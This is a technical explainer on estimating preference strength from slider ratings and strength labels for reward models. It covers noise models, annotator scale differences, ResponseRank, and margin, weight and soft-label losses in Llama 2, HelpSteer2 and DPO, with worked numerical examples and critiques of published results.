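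None of these models accounts for a pile of ratings at exactly zero. Taverne and Lambert divide a beta distribution into one slice per position and add an extra probability π to any single position. If that position is zero, the likelihood of a zero is π + (1 - π)B, where B is the probability of the middle slice. The likelihood of any other rating is (1 - π) times the probability of its slice. Estimating π well takes a lot of data. In their simulations on a six-level scale, the constant in the formula for π had a true value of -4.5, and the typical error in estimating it was 2.3 with 300 answers and 0.9 with 900. A few dozen marks from one annotator would be too few to estimate it well. It is easier to start the slider without a handle, or to require the annotator to move it, so that a zero is at least deliberate.

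### The cost of one slip

Suppose the robot predicts 0.3 and the customer, distracted, marks -0.8. The loss for a mark is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats, so each extra nat means the mark was 2.7 times less likely. The table gives the loss for a mark at 0.3 and for the mistaken mark at -0.8, with ε = 0.1.

| Noise model | Mark of 0.3 | Mark of -0.8 |
|---|---|---|
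| Normal, σ = 0.1 | 1.0 | 58.4 |
| Double-exponential, σ = 0.1 | 0.7 | 15.8 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Normal, σ = 0.1, with 5% random marks | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Normal, σ = 0.35 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

At σ = 0.1, the normal model gives the slip almost zero probability, so the robot will fit many good marks less closely to reduce the error on one bad one. If the customer answers the same query ten times, marking 0.3 nine times and -0.8 once, the best estimate of ψ under normal errors is the average, 0.19. With β = 2, this implies a reward gap of 0.38 instead of 0.6.

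Heavy-tailed distributions give large misses more probability than a Gaussian does. The double-exponential density is proportional to exp(-√2·|μ - ψ|/σ), so the negative log-likelihood grows with the size of the miss instead of its square. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a density proportional to (1 + (μ - ψ)²/(3s²))⁻², where s is its scale, and its negative log-likelihood grows even more slowly for large misses. These models fit when misses of every size occur but larger ones are rarer.

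The study by Angelike and Reips gives some evidence that errors have heavy tails. If each person's errors were normal and centred on the right position, the standard deviation of the absolute errors would be about three quarters of their mean. With sliders, the standard deviation was 4.34 points, or 1.2 times the mean. Participants varied very widely, so a few careless people may explain much of the excess.

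A mixture model treats slips as a separate kind of answer. If a share p of marks is random and the slider has 21 positions, the probability of a mark is

(1 - p) × (its probability under the normal model) + p/21.

With p = 0.05, the second term is at least 0.0024 for every position, so no mark can add more than about 6 nats to the loss. In the example with ten answers, the best estimate of ψ is now almost exactly 0.3. The model also gives marks gradually less weight as they become more doubtful. If σ = 0.1 and the robot predicted 0.3, a mark of 0.6 has a 30 per cent chance of being random, while a mark of 0.3 has a chance of less than 1 per cent.

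If the customer never slips, assuming that 5 per cent of marks are random lowers the log-likelihood by at most 0.05 nats per mark. The same assumption raises the log-likelihood of a single slip of this size by 52 nats, so it improves the overall fit even if she slips only once in a thousand answers.

Random marks should be spread over the whole slider. An annotator who confuses the left and right videos instead marks about -0.7 when she means 0.7. The analyst can allow for this by adding a third component centred on -ψ. But when ψ is near zero, such reversals look like ordinary error.

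### Noise that varies between queries

Some comparisons are harder than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates this with yes-or-no labels for robot movements, changing between 10 and 40 per cent of them to the wrong answer. In one version, pairs of similar trajectories were more likely to be mislabelled. In another, the wrong labels went to the pairs whose predicted rewards were closest.

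In tests, the performance of RIME, a method designed to filter out wrong labels, fell sharply under some kinds of query-dependent noise, and methods with no filter did better in most settings. In a walking task, however, RIME performed better with errors linked to the force in the robot's joints than with random errors. Some of the simulated errors are also unrealistic. The rule for close pairs always gives the wrong answer, whereas a person who can't tell two videos apart should be right about half the time.

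With a slider, the analyst can let the noise scale σ depend on the query, for example with ln σ = b₀ + b₁z, where z is the number of features on which the videos differ or the length of the texts. Kosmidis and Zeileis describe a censored normal model with a separate formula of this kind for the noise.

Suppose two queries have the same reward gap. In one, the videos differ only in the drink, and the customer marks 0.3. In the other, they also differ in route and distance, and she marks 0.6. If both marks have the same noise, the best estimate of ψ is 0.45. If σ is 0.1 for the simple query and 0.35 for the complicated one, weighting each mark by 1/σ² gives an estimate of 0.32. With β = 2, the estimated gap falls from 0.90 to 0.65.

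An analyst can mistake noise for weak preference. In yes-or-no data the two can be impossible to separate, because choices reveal only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise. Liu and colleagues describe models in which a reliability parameter multiplies the reward gap, so low reliability can look the same as a small gap.

Near the middle of the scale, repeated slider marks can separate the gap from the noise, because their average shows the strength of the preference and their spread shows the noise. This is harder near the ends, where the slider cuts off errors that would go past its limit. If the gap is 0.9β, the average mark is 0.89 at σ = 0.1 but only 0.80 at σ = 0.35. Random marks also pull the average toward zero. If 30 per cent of the marks on long texts are random, a true rating of 0.5 averages 0.35, and an analyst who looks only at averages would conclude that people care less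 about the differences between long texts.

### Estimating the noise scale

The most direct way to estimate σ is to ask the same query twice, with other queries in between. If the two marks differ by d, and both are well away from the ends of the scale, the expected value of d² is 2σ², so the estimate is the square root of half the average d². With normal errors, 50 repeated pairs give an estimate of σ with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Annotators may remember their first answer, which makes the estimate too small.

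Repeating a query measures only how inconsistently a person answers it. If the customer dislikes a sound the robot makes, and the robot has no feature for that sound, both of her marks will be off by the same amount. Held-out likelihood includes such errors because it scores each σ by how well the fitted model predicts marks set aside beforehand. It can also compare different noise models. The analyst should check the final choice on people whose marks were not used to make it.

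The two estimates are most useful together. Suppose that repeated queries give σ = 0.15 and held-out likelihood gives 0.35. The difference in variance is 0.35² - 0.15² = 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.32, which suggests a missing feature or a wrong response curve. Averaging ten answers to the same query wouldn't reduce this part of the error. The average would still be off by about 0.32, but a model that treats all the error as independent would predict an error of 0.11.

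Wilde and colleagues chose σ = 0.35 by held-out likelihood, using only 30 held-out marks from three pilot participants, all men aged 27 to 40. Even if the normal model were correct and all three people had the same σ, 30 marks would leave a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.47. Three people also provide almost no information about how much σ varies in a population, yet the researchers used 0.35 for all 32 participants in the main studies.

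A few slips could also have produced the result. Suppose 27 of the 30 marks scatter around the correct predictions with σ = 0.1, and the other three miss by 1.1, like the slip from 0.3 to -0.8. The best-fitting normal σ is then 0.36. A mixture model would describe such data much better, with σ near 0.1 and one mark in ten treated as random. It would also let the robot learn far more from each good mark.

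The main studies give another reason for doubt. Guessing evenly among the slider's 21 positions gives ten held-out marks a log-likelihood of 10 × ln(1/21) = -30.4. After ten well-chosen slider queries, the average log-likelihoods in the two studies were -29.7 and -28.8, so if the logarithms are natural, the learned models predicted new marks hardly better than guessing. Ten queries may have been too few to learn the weights, but σ = 0.35 also spreads the predictions so widely that even a robot that knew every ψ exactly would average only about -26.7 for marks near the middle of the slider. Wilde and colleagues suggest learning σ during the interaction or replacing the normal error with another distribution.

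## Allowing for people who use the scale differently

A robot that serves one customer needs to estimate only that customer's saturation point, β, the reward gap at which they push the slider to its end. Pooling ratings from many people is harder because annotators can agree about every reward and still use the slider differently. When Wilde and colleagues simulated users with identical weights answering the same 20 queries, those with larger saturation parameters kept the slider closer to the middle.

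Suppose that Ana and Ben have the same latent rewards and make no errors, but Ana's β is 1 and Ben's is 4. For a reward gap of 0.8, Ana marks 0.8 and Ben marks 0.2. An analyst who fits one line to both marks gets a rating of 0.5, which implies β = 1.6 and is wrong for both people. Each mark misses the line by 0.3, so the analyst also infers a noise scale of σ = 0.3, even though neither person made an error.

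The learned reward is distorted more when Ana and Ben rate different things. Suppose juice is worth 0.8 more than water, and avoiding two seconds over the stove is worth 0.4. If Ben rates the drinks and Ana rates the routes, he marks 0.2 and she marks 0.4. The pooled fit then makes avoiding the stove twice as important as getting juice, when it should be half as important. A robot that can fetch juice only by spending two seconds over the stove would wrongly bring water. Assigning comparisons to annotators at random prevents this systematic reversal, but the difference in scales still adds noise.

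Analysts have four main remedies:

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor examples shown before rating | Examples whose strength everyone sees alike | People may disagree about the examples |
| Standardising each person's marks | Many marks per person, on similar comparisons | It also removes real differences in strength |
| A personal β and σ with a shared prior | Annotator identities, a shared reward and several marks per person | It assumes the shape of the response curve |
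| Using only the order of each person's marks | At least two marks of different strength per person | It discards the distances between marks |

### Anchors and standardised marks

Anchor examples show annotators what a position on the scale means. A developer might show a pair in which one answer gives dangerous medical advice and explain that the pair deserves a 1. If Ana and Ben both see a reward gap of 2 in that pair, they should both rate with β = 2 afterwards. The anchor works from the first rating, but if the gap is 2 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, it leads them to use different values of β, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

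Anchors also do not make people consistent. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowdworkers rated how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were, from -4 to 4, with example words for both ends and the middle. They rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. When a worker's two ratings differed, the average difference was 1.27 points, or 0.32 on a slider from -1 to 1. Since the smallest possible difference is one point, at least 73 per cent of these differences were exactly one point. The study compared this scale with a method in which people only pick the best and worst of several items, so it does not show how much the example words helped.

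To standardise, the analyst divides each person's marks by their typical size, which is the square root of the average squared mark. Subtracting the person's mean as well would be a mistake, because it moves the zero that means "no preference". If Ana marks gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 as 0.4 and 0.8, and Ben marks the same gaps as 0.1 and 0.2, the typical sizes of their marks are 0.63 and 0.16. After division, both have marks of 0.63 and 1.26.

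The correction fails when people rate different comparisons. If Ben instead rates gaps of 1.6 and 3.2, his standardised marks are still 0.63 and 1.26, although his gaps are four times as large as Ana's. Noise also weakens the correction, because it enlarges small marks proportionally more than large ones. With σ = 0.35 and the original gaps, the typical sizes become about 0.72 for Ana and 0.38 for Ben, and Ana's standardised marks are still on average 2.1 times as large as Ben's, compared with four times before standardising.

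Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote a programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They suggest that such corrections fail because each person may supply too few scores, and because people's scales may differ in more complicated ways than a shift and a stretch. Peer reviewers usually score only a handful of papers, so the warning applies most directly to annotators with few ratings.

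### A personal scale with a shared prior

A hierarchical model gives each annotator j a saturation point βⱼ and a noise scale σⱼ, and assumes these values come from distributions shared by all annotators. For instance, ln βⱼ and ln σⱼ could each follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread the analyst estimates from everyone's ratings. The estimates for annotators with many ratings then depend mostly on their own ratings, while the estimates for those with few stay close to the average.

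The arithmetic is easiest to see with the slope a = 1/β, which is 1 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. The estimate for one person is

a = ω × (slope from own marks) + (1 - ω) × (population mean), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ is the standard deviation of slopes across people and V is the sampling variance of the person's own slope. If the gaps are known and no marks reach the ends, V is σ² divided by the number of marks and by the average squared gap.

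If σ = 0.35, gaps have a typical size of 0.6, and slopes in the population have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then ω is 0.57 with five marks. If Ben's own marks give a slope of 0.25, his estimate is 0.40, or β = 2.5. With 20 marks that give the same slope, ω is 0.84 and his estimate is 0.31, or β = 3.3.

Without the prior, a few marks may not determine β at all. The table shows the 95 per cent intervals under the same assumptions when the estimates equal the true values.

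| Marks per person | Ana's β (true value 1) | Ben's β (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 1.3 to infinity |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 2.0 to infinity |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 2.7 to 7.4 |

Ben's interval has no upper limit at 20 marks because his marks still fit a slope of zero, which would mean they don't depend on the gap. People who stay near the middle of the slider are therefore the hardest to calibrate. Their marks should also get less weight, because converting a mark into a gap multiplies its error by β. With the same σ on the slider, the error is 0.35 for Ana and 1.4 for Ben, so one of Ana's marks gives as much information about a gap as 16 of Ben's.

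Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested this kind of shrinkage on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored individual chatbot responses from 0 to 100. A shared reward model predicted each score, and the method then fitted a line, with its own offset and slope, for each of 1,394 people. On held-out scores, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with shrunken lines. Separate lines did not match the single line until there were 20 ratings per person. Shrunken lines did better than the single line from five ratings onward, but worse at around three ratings.

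These results probably exaggerate what a personal scale can do for preference sliders. Shrinking both the offsets and the slopes reduced the error by 8.58 per cent, while shrinking only the offsets reduced it by 7.46 per cent and shrinking only the slopes by 0.74 per cent. An offset describes how generously someone scores a single response, and it cancels when the person compares two responses. In a comparison, an offset would mean a habit of favouring the left or right option. A personal β corresponds to the slope, which contributed little here. On MultiPref, where people compare responses on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an improvement of 18 per cent, but the observed improvement was 0.47 per cent.

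Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of people, since it pulls estimates towards the average even for those who truly use the scale unusually. Grouping people by demographics would not replace personal estimates, because only gender, of six characteristics tested, had a reliable link to the offset, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. Accuracy at picking the better response stayed at 68.34 per cent, because adjusting one person's predicted scores along a rising line doesn't change their order.

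*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies a hierarchical model to comparisons made by mental-health experts. It adds an offset and a slope for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model, penalises extreme values and restricts the slopes to between 0.5 and 2. The steepest allowed slope is four times the shallowest, which is just enough to cover the difference between Ana and Ben. The limits are cautious because the aim was to remove some noise while keeping most of the differences between experts.

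*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) traces models of this kind for yes-or-no labels to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 gave each annotator separate error rates for positive and negative cases. The paper rules out annotators who systematically give the wrong answer, since otherwise two opposite solutions can fit the same data. Slider models have the same problem, because reversing the sign of every reward and every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Requiring β to be positive removes this ambiguity.

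A shared prior cannot separate how people use the scale from how strongly they feel. If Ben cared only a quarter as much as Ana about every feature and had β = 1, he would make the same marks as he does now. The model attributes the difference between his marks and Ana's to β because it assumes a shared reward. If annotators do differ in how much they care, this assumption gives too much influence to the preferences of those who care less.

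### ResponseRank

Using only the order of each person's marks avoids having to estimate β. For gaps of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, Ana marks 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, while Ben marks 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The order is the same, and it would survive any other increasing response curve. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, turns this order into a training loss:

1. Divide the comparisons into strata, groups within which a signal of strength means roughly the same thing. A stratum might contain one annotator's comparisons.
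2. Write each comparison with the preferred option first, so that its reward gap s should be positive.
3. Sort the comparisons within each stratum from the strongest preference to the weakest.
4. Add an artificial element at the bottom of the ranking, with its value fixed at zero.
5. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible under the Plackett-Luce model.

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top. At each step, it picks one of the remaining elements with probability proportional to exp(s). For three comparisons with gaps s₁, s₂ and s₃, ranked in that order, the probability is

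[exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1)] × [exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1)] × [exp(s₃)/(exp(s₃) + 1)].

Each 1 is exp(0), the contribution of the fixed element. The loss is the negative logarithm of the whole product. The table shows this loss for three reward models, along with the Bradley-Terry loss for the same choices.

| Predicted gaps, strongest stated preference first | Three factors | ResponseRank loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
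|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.58, 0.51, 0.62 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.88 | 3.58 | 0.91 |
| 2, 1, -0.5 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.38 | 1.90 | 1.41 |

The reward models in the top two rows predict every choice correctly, so Bradley-Terry gives them the same loss, but ResponseRank penalises the one that reverses the strengths. The model in the bottom row orders the strengths correctly but predicts the wrong winner for the weakest preference. The fixed element raises the loss because the predicted gap for that preference is below zero and so ranks beneath it.

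When a stratum has only one comparison, the only factor left is exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), which equals logistic(s), the Bradley-Terry probability. An analyst can therefore mix ratings with plain choices by putting each choice in its own stratum. In longer rankings, the loss is roughly Bradley-Terry with an added requirement that stronger preferences have larger gaps.

When the rankings are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so it does not determine how large they should be. For example, doubling the gaps in the top row to 4, 2 and 1 lowers the loss from 1.70 to 0.91. As with Bradley-Terry, contradictions in the data or limits on the model have to stop this growth.

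### Results with other signals of strength

In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues inferred preference strength from response time, assuming people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Each of 100 runs had 50 training comparisons in five strata, and a random multiplier made responses slower in some strata than in others. The choices came from a rule without errors, a noisy Bradley-Terry model, or a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. The table gives the correlation between true and learned gap sizes (the Pearson Distance Correlation), followed by accuracy at predicting new choices.

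| Simulated choices | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.42, 73.3% |
| Noisy Bradley-Terry | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.38, 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50, 76.3% | 0.56, 77.7% | 0.33, 69.9% |

These accuracies fit the earlier figure that ResponseRank needs 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match Bradley-Terry. The paper's text describes the version without strata as slightly better than Bradley-Terry, but in its tables that version does worse on both measures in all three settings. When all the strata had the same speed, removing them barely changed the correlation in the error-free setting, which was 0.66 with strata and 0.65 without. Ranking therefore solves the problem of Ana and Ben only if the analyst also keeps their rankings separate.

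For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of about 10,000 response pairs. They repeated the training with 30 random splits and tested on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark:

| Method and signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no strength signal | 52.6% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7% |
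| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank, agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry using about 30 per cent fewer pairs. This saving is misleading if annotators' time is the main expense, because measuring agreement takes four annotations per pair and Bradley-Terry used only one. Ordering pairs by response time worked no better than ordering them at random. The recorded times included extra tasks, such as writing justifications, which may have hidden any link between response time and preference strength.

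In the control experiments, the signal was the true difference in simulated return between two clips. The researchers trained reward models on 4,000 comparisons in each of four environments, then trained policies on the learned rewards, with five runs per method.

| Environment | Final return, Bradley-Terry | Final return, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
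| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Highway merging | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

The 95 per cent intervals overlap in every environment, so these results are at best suggestive.

These signals were response times, annotator agreement, simulated returns and one two-level label. None was a slider position, so the case for using ResponseRank on slider ratings is an inference. The closest evidence is the stated strength in MultiPref, where annotators called a preference "slight" or "clear" and each annotator had a separate stratum. The gain over Bradley-Terry was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, so for them the method was the same as Bradley-Terry. A slider would produce fewer ties and allow longer rankings.

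Slider noise would still put many pairs in the wrong order. At σ = 0.35, Ana would reverse the order of gaps of 0.8 and 0.4 about 21 per cent of the time, and Ben, whose marks lie closer together, would do so about 42 per cent of the time. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement values, full-length rankings did worse than Bradley-Terry, while rankings of two comparisons were affected much less. Short rankings therefore seem safer for slider marks this noisy.

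### What the order leaves out

Marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same ranking as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, although they describe very different preferences. Comparisons marked at the end of the slider are tied, so their order is unknown. ResponseRank also drops comparisons without a preferred option. Rankings within each person cannot show whether Ana's comparisons involved larger gaps than Ben's, and only the shared reward model connects their comparisons.

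In simulations where all strata had the same speed and choices had no errors, a regression that used the actual response times and the correct formula for them reached a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for ResponseRank. When speeds varied, the regression's correlation fell to 0.23, while ResponseRank's was 0.67. In these simulations, giving up the distances lowered the correlation much less than wrongly assuming a common scale did.

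Wang and Shah prove that the numbers contain some information even when all we know about people's scales is that larger gaps get higher marks. Suppose two comparisons have gaps of 0.8 and 0.4, and Ana and Ben are randomly assigned one each. Neither can rank the two comparisons after seeing only one, so a method that uses only order has to guess which gap is larger. If Ana gets the larger gap, she marks 0.8 and Ben marks 0.1, so the higher mark belongs to the larger gap. If Ben gets it, he marks 0.2 and Ana marks 0.4, so the higher mark belongs to the smaller gap. Always trusting the higher mark is therefore right half the time.

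The marks differ by 0.7 in the case where the higher one is right and by 0.2 where it is wrong. Wang and Shah choose the higher mark with probability (1 + d/(1 + d))/2, where d is the difference between the marks. That gives a 71 per cent chance of being right in the first case and 42 per cent in the second, or 56 per cent overall. They show that this rule beats guessing for any two increasing scales, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee this. However, they limit the argument to settings where people rate carefully, such as peer review, because people who rate quickly may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

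## Using strength labels to train language models

Developers of language models rarely ask annotators to rate preference strength on a slider. Annotators for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses, and labelled it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (also used when they were unsure). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used three levels, from slightly better to much better, with no option for a tie.

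According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often discard the strength label and keep only which response was preferred. Those who use the label usually alter the Bradley-Terry loss instead of modelling how annotators choose it. In the formulas below, s is the learned reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Values, strongest level first |
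|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | -ln logistic(s) | None |
| Margin | -ln logistic(s - m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weight | -w · ln logistic(s) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | -p · ln logistic(s) - (1 - p) · ln logistic(-s) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin comes from Llama 2, whose developers also tried smaller values of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM as a second reward model that uses a margin. Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted loss, in which a weight of 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times.

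*Beyond Binary Preferences* attributes the soft-label loss to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. The four probabilities in the table are illustrative values from *Beyond Binary Preferences*, and Apple may have used others. The paper also notes that developers choose all these numbers by hand and must choose them again whenever the levels change.

### The gap each loss produces

Training raises or lowers s in proportion to the slope of the loss. The table gives the upward push on s for a comparison at the strongest level.

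| Learned gap s | Plain | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | -0.04 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight each give about three times the plain push. But the weight acts most strongly on pairs that the model has in the wrong order and fades quickly once the order is right, while the margin keeps widening a gap that is already large. An annotator's careless mistake can therefore do more damage with the weight. If an annotator clicks "significantly better" on the wrong side and the model correctly has s = -3, the push in the wrong direction is 2.86 with the weight, but it cannot exceed 1 with the margin.

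The soft label is the only one of the four with a finite target when every annotator gives the same answer. Its push on the gap s is p - logistic(s), which is zero at s = ln(p/(1 - p)). Labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 therefore have target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the model has a gap of 1 for a pair labelled 0.65, training reduces it towards 0.62.

With a margin or a weight, the loss keeps falling as the gap s grows. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 still leaves a push of 0.50, so the margin is not a target. In practice, the gaps stop growing because training ends or because a change that widens one gap narrows another. Llama 2's developers stopped after one pass through the data because they found that longer training could overfit.

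The levels still affect how far apart the gaps end up. Suppose that a model can adjust each gap separately, in many small steps. Once s is large, the push is close to w · exp(m - s), where w = 1 for the margin loss and m = 0 for the weighted loss. After a long training time t, the gap is then approximately

s = ln t + m + ln w.

A weight of 3 therefore eventually has the same effect as a margin of ln 3, or 1.10. The reward gap for pairs at the strongest level ends up larger than the gap for "slightly better" pairs by 2 with margins of 3 and 1, by 1.10 with weights of 3 and 1, and by 1.85 with soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75. With the plain loss, the two gaps end up equal. These figures are only a guide, because a real reward model shares its parameters across all pairs.

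When annotators disagree, every loss has a finite target, but these targets differ greatly. Suppose two annotators call the first response significantly better and a third calls the second response slightly better.

| Loss | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| Plain | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | ln 6 = 1.79 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 3.03 |

The weighted loss treats the labels as six votes against one. The margin loss gives a gap slightly above 3 because the two majority labels outweigh the third until s passes their margin. The three labels don't determine which gap is correct without a model of how people assign levels.

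Such conflicts are common. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that graders' preferences differed on about 20 to 30 per cent of the preference data Apple sampled. Developers may also remove conflicts before training. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three most similar, and rounded their average. They dropped pairs where those three labels spanned more than two points, which would have included the pair in the example. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. The two filters removed 10 and 22 per cent of the data respectively, leaving 7,118 pairs.

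### Results for reward models

Llama 2's developers tested margins on the helpfulness reward model. The table shows how often the model picked the response annotators preferred at each strength level.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
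| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is at most 1.6 percentage points for the strongest preferences and half a point on average. The developers held out 1,000 comparisons from each of at most 14 weekly batches, so each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points or more. All three models were tested on the same comparisons, so the differences between them are more reliable than this standard error implies, but they are still small.

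Margins also split the reward scores into a high and a low cluster, more sharply when the margins were larger. Llama 2's developers saw this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept Llama 2's training objective but dropped the margin term, because the improvement from it diminished as the amount of data grew. One possible explanation is that, with more pairs to pool evidence from, the reward model can learn more about preference strength from choices alone. Another is that strong preferences became rarer. During Llama 2's development, the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply as the model improved and its responses became harder to tell apart. Those labels have a margin of zero, so the margin loss for them is the same as the plain loss.

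Wang and colleagues compared three of the losses on a 70-billion-parameter model, using margins and weights of 1, 2 and 3, and measured accuracy on RewardBench. They repeated the test starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 per cent by itself.

| Loss | Usual starting point | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
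| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

They conclude that the weighted loss makes the best use of the strength labels. The advantage is plausible but not uniform. On the reasoning questions, the plain loss scored 97.9 per cent, ahead of the weighted loss at 96.0 and the margin loss at 94.8. The benchmark has 2,985 questions, so chance alone gives each overall score a standard error of about half a point. It also tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order, so a model could do well even if the gaps between its scores were the wrong size.

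### Offsets in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It uses the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. With a penalty of weight b, the best model gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r/b)/Z,

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

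r = b · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + b · ln Z.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, the gap is

s = b · [ln(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) - ln(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))].

DPO applies the plain loss to this gap and trains the language model directly. With an offset m, the loss becomes -ln logistic(s - m), the same as for a reward model with a margin.

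The offset can require large changes in a response's probability. With b = 0.05, a value that Khorasani and colleagues use, a gap of 1 requires the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e²⁰. The change per token is much smaller, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. For a 365-token response, raising each token's probability by about 6 per cent is enough if the rejected response's probability stays the same. A gap of 3 requires about 18 per cent.

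*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes the original form of DPO with an offset (ODPO) as using a reward model both to label the pairs and to supply the offsets. Strength labels can also supply the offsets. Wang and colleagues trained DPO versions of the plain, margin and weighted losses and compared the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges their answers. The win rates were 40.4 per cent for the plain loss, 41.1 for the margin loss and 41.0 for the weighted loss, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The weighted loss did best on MT Bench and Arena Hard, but also by very little. Wang and colleagues take the results as support for modelling strength, but the differences seem too small for that conclusion.

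### Margins from comparisons of comparisons

Some developers do not use strength labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained several reward models and used the average gap between their scores for two responses as the margin. This margin contains no new human judgement of strength. It helped slightly in separating similar responses, whereas soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not.

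Chittepu and colleagues propose asking for such a judgement in an easier form. The annotator sees two comparisons and says which is the stronger preference. One comparison might be accurate against dangerous medical advice, and the other an answer with its spelling corrected against the original. If she says that the medical preference is stronger, the learned gap for the spelling pair becomes the margin for the medical pair:

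loss = -ln logistic(s_strong - s_weak).

The prompts can differ, so these labels contain information about trade-offs between prompts that ordinary choices lack. Like ResponseRank, the method uses only order and doesn't assume equal steps between levels.

If training can change both gaps, the model can reduce the loss by lowering s_weak instead of raising s_strong. For example, the loss is 0.47 when s_strong = 1 and s_weak = 0.5. Moving s_weak to -2 would reduce it to 0.05, but would also reverse a preference that the annotator had expressed. Chittepu and colleagues therefore treat s_weak as a constant at each training step. They also limit it to a range from zero to a chosen maximum and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model, because otherwise the margins could grow and make training unstable.

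Which comparisons are paired also matters, because only the stronger member of each pair trains the model. With random pairing, the model trains on a preference stronger than 90 per cent of the others about nine times as often as on one stronger than only 10 per cent. Random pairing therefore combines a margin with a form of weighting. Iterative pairing instead matches every preference with the same number of weaker ones. This gives weak preferences equal influence, but it is harder to do with real annotators because one has to discard each match in which the chosen preference turns out to be the weaker one.

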